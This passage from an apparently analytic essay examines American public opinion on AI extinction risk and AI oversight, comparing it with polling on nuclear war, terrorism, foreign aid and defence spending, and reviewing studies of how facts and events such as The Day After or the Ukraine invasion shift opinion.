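The disagreement is more informative, because the researchers asked a new sample to explain their answers and then sorted the explanations of those who disagreed, roughly 330 people. The results are in Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. (CAIS is the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that published the statement.)

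| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will keep control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |

Many of the people in the first row objected to the ranking, not to action on AI. One thought it unfair to put AI on the scale of large world crises but conceded that AI "isn't inherently good". Others who rejected the idea of extinction still wanted AI monitored. The 26 per cent therefore overstates opposition to oversight, and a campaigner who drops the comparison with nuclear war might make a less dramatic case but keep the support of some of these people. Rethink Priorities cautions that the comments can't show whether the comparison itself put anyone off.

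An explainer could correct few of these objections. The clearest factual misunderstandings are that a computer can only do what it was programmed to do and that it would need a body to cause harm. They fall under the categories "human control" and "incapacity", which cover at most about 14 per cent of the people who disagreed, or under 4 per cent of the public. Many more held a view about priorities, which facts about AI alone cannot settle. "Not yet" is the reason most likely to have become outdated. One respondent cited a phone assistant's failure to take dictation, three years before AI agents broke into companies' networks.

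### Party division

Three polls each cover several dangers in one questionnaire, so we can compare party gaps without changing pollster. The oldest is the Chicago Council's 2023 survey of 3,242 adults, which El Baz and Park describe in *Americans More Concerned about Threats at Home Than Abroad*.

| What people said | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour raising defence spending to $1.14 trillion | YouGov, July 2026 | 11% | 65% | 54 |
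| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, July 2026 | 68% | 56% | 12 |
| Nuclear war is a likely cause of extinction | YouGov, August 2025 | 56% | 55% | 1 |
| A pandemic is | YouGov, August 2025 | 35% | 19% | 16 |
| AI is | YouGov, August 2025 | 12% | 18% | 6 |
| Cyber attacks are a critical threat | El Baz and Park, 2023 | 72% | 74% | 2 |
| International terrorism is | El Baz and Park, 2023 | 50% | 59% | 9 |
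| Iran's nuclear programme is | El Baz and Park, 2023 | 45% | 56% | 11 |
| AI is the greatest threat to humanity | El Baz and Park, 2023 | 7% | 22% | 15 |

The partisan gap in opinion on AI is similar to the gaps on terrorism and foreign nuclear programmes, and unlike the gap on the defence budget. It is far smaller than the gap on climate change, which 82 per cent of Democrats and 16 per cent of Republicans called a critical threat in 2023.

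Surveys differ on which party is more worried about AI. Republicans were more likely to single out AI in 2023 and 2025, but by 2026 Democrats were more likely to say it was moving too fast. In another YouGov survey, Democrats were also more concerned that some technology would end the human race, by 46 per cent to 37. The question format explains part of the reversal. The Chicago Council's question let people choose only one greatest threat, and half of Democrats chose climate change, against 9 per cent of Republicans. Among people who chose something else, about the same share of each party chose nuclear war (54 and 55 per cent), and the gap on AI shrank from 15 points to 10. Some real difference therefore remained in 2023, and the change of president since then may explain some of the shift.

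Modest disagreement about a threat can quickly become a large disagreement about a programme, as happened with Iran. In 2023 Democrats and Republicans were 11 points apart on whether Iran's nuclear ambitions were a critical threat. By July 2026 the United States was at war with Iran, and 85 per cent of Democrats but only 28 per cent of Republicans told YouGov that the country was spending too much on the war. AI oversight has so far been cheap and mostly voluntary. A costly agency championed by one party's president, which the other party's voters would have to help pay for, could divide people far more than the idea of testing does.

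### Spending and attention

Americans like most government programmes when asked about them by name, but dislike government spending in general. *Americans Want Lower Taxes, Higher Government Spending* (Draeger 2026) reports a February poll in which majorities wanted more money for Social Security, Medicare and veterans, yet 43 per cent wanted total spending cut and 28 per cent wanted it raised. Foreign aid was one of two exceptions to the support for individual programmes, with 49 per cent for cutting it and 21 per cent for raising it. In an April Verasight poll, voters were far more likely to say that the government spent too much on the military than on any other category, according to FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want the government to spend more on social programs* (2026).

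This pattern suggests that a line marked "AI safety testing" would probably do well on such a list, whatever people knew about it. It is more useful to ask which of the two groups it would join once a campaign against it had started. Critics of foreign aid and the Pentagon can cite a spending figure and a specific complaint, but hardly anyone has campaigned against the budget of an AI testing office.

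Biological preparedness, the nearest equivalent to pandemic preparedness with comparable figures, has moderate public support. In a poll described by The Daily Signal, a conservative American news site, 52 per cent called it a top or high priority for the country. In the same poll, 37 per cent were concerned about terrorism, 35 per cent about the spread of nuclear weapons, 34 per cent about cyber attacks on critical infrastructure and 29 per cent about biological threats. These figures cannot be compared with those from the defence question in the YouGov poll, because it is easier to call something a priority than to pay for it.

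Few voters rank AI as a top issue, but the same is true of national security. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27 per cent of 3,008 registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues. Expecting extinction made almost no difference to that choice. Jain's figures imply that about 7 per cent of those who expected it prioritised AI, compared with about 5 per cent of everyone else. Established security programmes, though, get funding without constant public attention. FiftyPlusOne notes that only about one person in ten names national security and foreign policy as the top issue, yet the country spends hundreds of billions of dollars on them every year.

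### What people know about older programmes

In the July poll's quiz about nuclear weapons, 77 per cent of American respondents correctly said that the United States has them, and 75 per cent said that Russia does. The figure was 67 per cent for China, 45 for Israel, 39 for the United Kingdom, 34 for Pakistan and 33 for France, a close US ally.

In the same poll, 72 per cent were concerned about Pakistan possessing nuclear weapons, so at least 38 per cent of adults were concerned about an arsenal they had not identified. Many of them were presumably reacting to the idea of a Pakistani bomb, just as people who have never heard of an AI law can call the present rules inadequate. This resemblance weakens the sceptics' suggestion that ignorance makes support for AI oversight unusually hollow. The same reasoning would make support hollow for nuclear non-proliferation, which Gallup's *Top U.S.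 Foreign Policy Priority* has ranked among the public's top foreign policy goals.

People also judge details they have no means of checking. Only 14 per cent of respondents in The Daily Signal's poll thought the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of medicines and medical supplies, was adequately stocked.

The older programmes have a record that people can judge, which AI oversight lacks. In August 2026 Gallup (2026) found that 55 per cent had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in the government to protect citizens from terrorism, and 45 per cent had little or none. In January 63 per cent of voters told Fox News that they lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. The questions differ, so the 18-point gap in lack of confidence is only a rough guide. People asked about AI regulation have to guess, whereas those asked about terrorism can think of airport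 searches, the FBI and the long period since the attacks of September 2001.

### Telling people the true budget

Foreign aid offers the best test of whether a fact changes support for a programme, because the public overestimates spending on it by so much. In a 2010 University of Maryland survey, the median guess was that 25 per cent of the federal budget went on foreign aid, and the median preferred share was 10 per cent. The true share was about 1 per cent.

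In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001), the American political scientist Martin Gilens told a random part of a national sample that foreign aid took less than one cent of every dollar the government spent. The share who wanted to cut aid was about 17 points lower in this group than among people who were told nothing. Another group, told that crime had been falling for years, was less keen to spend more on prisons. Both facts had the strongest effect on people who already knew a lot about politics, which is the opposite of what the deficit model predicts.

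Later work supports the result but also shows its limits. Thomas Scotto, Jason Reifler and colleagues repeated the test in the United States and Britain in *We Spend How Much?* (2017). Stating foreign aid as a percentage of the national budget reduced support for cuts in both countries, but much opposition remained. In 2025 the health research group KFF found that 58 per cent of Americans thought the country spent too much on aid, and 34 per cent still thought so after hearing that it was about 1 per cent of the budget. KFF asked the same people before and after they heard the figure, and had no comparison group.

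People want to cut a programme when they think its share of the budget is larger than they would like. If they learn that the true share is smaller than they would like, they should change their mind. Foreign aid's true share is below 10 per cent, so this should happen to anyone who really wanted 10 per cent to go on aid. If the 2010 answers had been firm preferences, nearly everyone who learned the true figure would have asked for more aid. Most didn't, so many people must dislike foreign aid whatever its share of the budget, and "10 per cent" was a way of saying "much less than now". The political scientist Vanessa Williamson adds that many Americans count military spending abroad as foreign aid. If so, some of their error is about what the term means.

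Facts about a large budget have the opposite effect. In 2005 the Maryland researchers showed people the main items of the discretionary federal budget and let them move the money around. Participants cut defence by 31 per cent on average. A similar exercise in 2012 produced a cut of about 18 per cent. Neither exercise had an uninformed group for comparison.

Learning a fact need not change an opinion. In 2014 the British government began sending taxpayers an itemised account of how it had spent their money. Lucy Barnes, Avi Feller and colleagues encouraged randomly chosen members of a national panel to read their accounts (*Information, Knowledge, and Attitudes*, 2018). Those people knew more about public spending afterwards, but their attitudes to government and redistribution did not change. The accounts covered every kind of spending, whereas Gilens chose the one item that people misjudge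 most.

Pollsters can also use information to produce a result. FiftyPlusOne describes a survey for the Peter G. Peterson Foundation, which campaigns to reduce the American national debt. The pollster told voters that economists of all persuasions agree that the debt can raise inflation, then found that 92 per cent were concerned about this effect.

The model has no value for *g* for AI oversight, because no one seems to have asked Americans what they think their government spends on testing AI models. Many would have no guess to correct. If they imagine a large agency, learning that the true figure is $10 million a year could make them want more spending. If they have never thought about it, the figure may reassure them that the work is under way. Gilens's result also suggests that the figure would change the opinions of politically knowledgeable people most, so an experiment should measure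 general political knowledge as well as knowledge of AI.

### The Day After

About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack, on 20 November 1983. Commentators expected it to turn the country against President Reagan's arms policy, and several teams of researchers were ready to measure any change.

Studies of *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, found that it changed opinion much less than commentators had expected. William Adams and colleagues interviewed national samples just before and just after the broadcast, and *Before and After The Day After* (1986) reports almost no change in opinion on nuclear policy. Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman followed the same people through the broadcast in *The Political Impact of Prime-Time Television* (1985). The film and the news coverage around it made nuclear war more prominent in people's minds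 but changed their views on defence far less. Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak, also in 1985, argued that polls on policy missed that viewers became more inclined to act against nuclear weapons. However, intentions that people report soon after a frightening film may not last.

People chose whether to watch the film, and even those who didn't were partly exposed to it because the whole country was discussing it. The studies are therefore weaker evidence than a randomised experiment and could have missed an effect. Roughly seven in ten Americans already supported a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons, which may also have left little room for support to rise. The result still matches the experiments with AI articles, in which alarm rose more than support for any policy. It counts against Trippenbach and colleagues' use of the film as an example of successful mobilisation. It also gives little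 support to campaigners who prefer extinction warnings, because this vivid warning barely changed what viewers wanted the government to do.

### Events, and how long they last

Real events have changed perceptions of danger much more than the film did. In January 2022, 43 per cent of Britons told YouGov that nuclear war was one of the most likely causes of human extinction. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the figure was 61 per cent, while the share naming climate change stayed at about 41 per cent. No text in the AI experiments changed a belief about risk by 18 points across a whole population.

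The alarm then faded. In February, 49 per cent of Americans told AP-NORC (2026) that the war had raised the chance of nuclear weapons being used somewhere in the world, down from 71 per cent in March 2022, when the question referred to Russia's "invasion". Concern about terrorism also fell over a longer period, with El Baz and Park reporting a 14-point drop between 2018 and 2023 in the share of Americans who called it a critical threat. In 2025 only 49 per cent said the same of North Korea's nuclear programme, the lowest figure on record, although the Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2025) points out that the programme had kept advancing. People seem to respond more to news of a danger than to its growth. That would explain why AI's place on YouGov's extinction list did not change while the technology advanced rapidly.

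Security programmes outlast the public alarm that led to them. Concern about terrorism has declined for years, but the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created after the September 2001 attacks, still exists. After a disaster, legislators are briefly willing to create an institution, which then has staff, a budget and allies who defend it. AI has had no disaster on that scale. The nearest equivalent was the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, and a few weeks later most members of Engagious' focus groups had not heard of it.

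*Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (Semafor, 2025) reports that nearly nine in ten American adults told Gallup in 2025 that foreign governments were at least somewhat likely to use AI to attack the United States within 20 years. The public might not recognise such an attack as an AI disaster, because it could appear as a power cut or a bank failure and the news would call it a cyber attack. People would then turn to the agencies they already know, so support could surge for the National Security Agency or the FBI while the office that tests AI models stayed little known.
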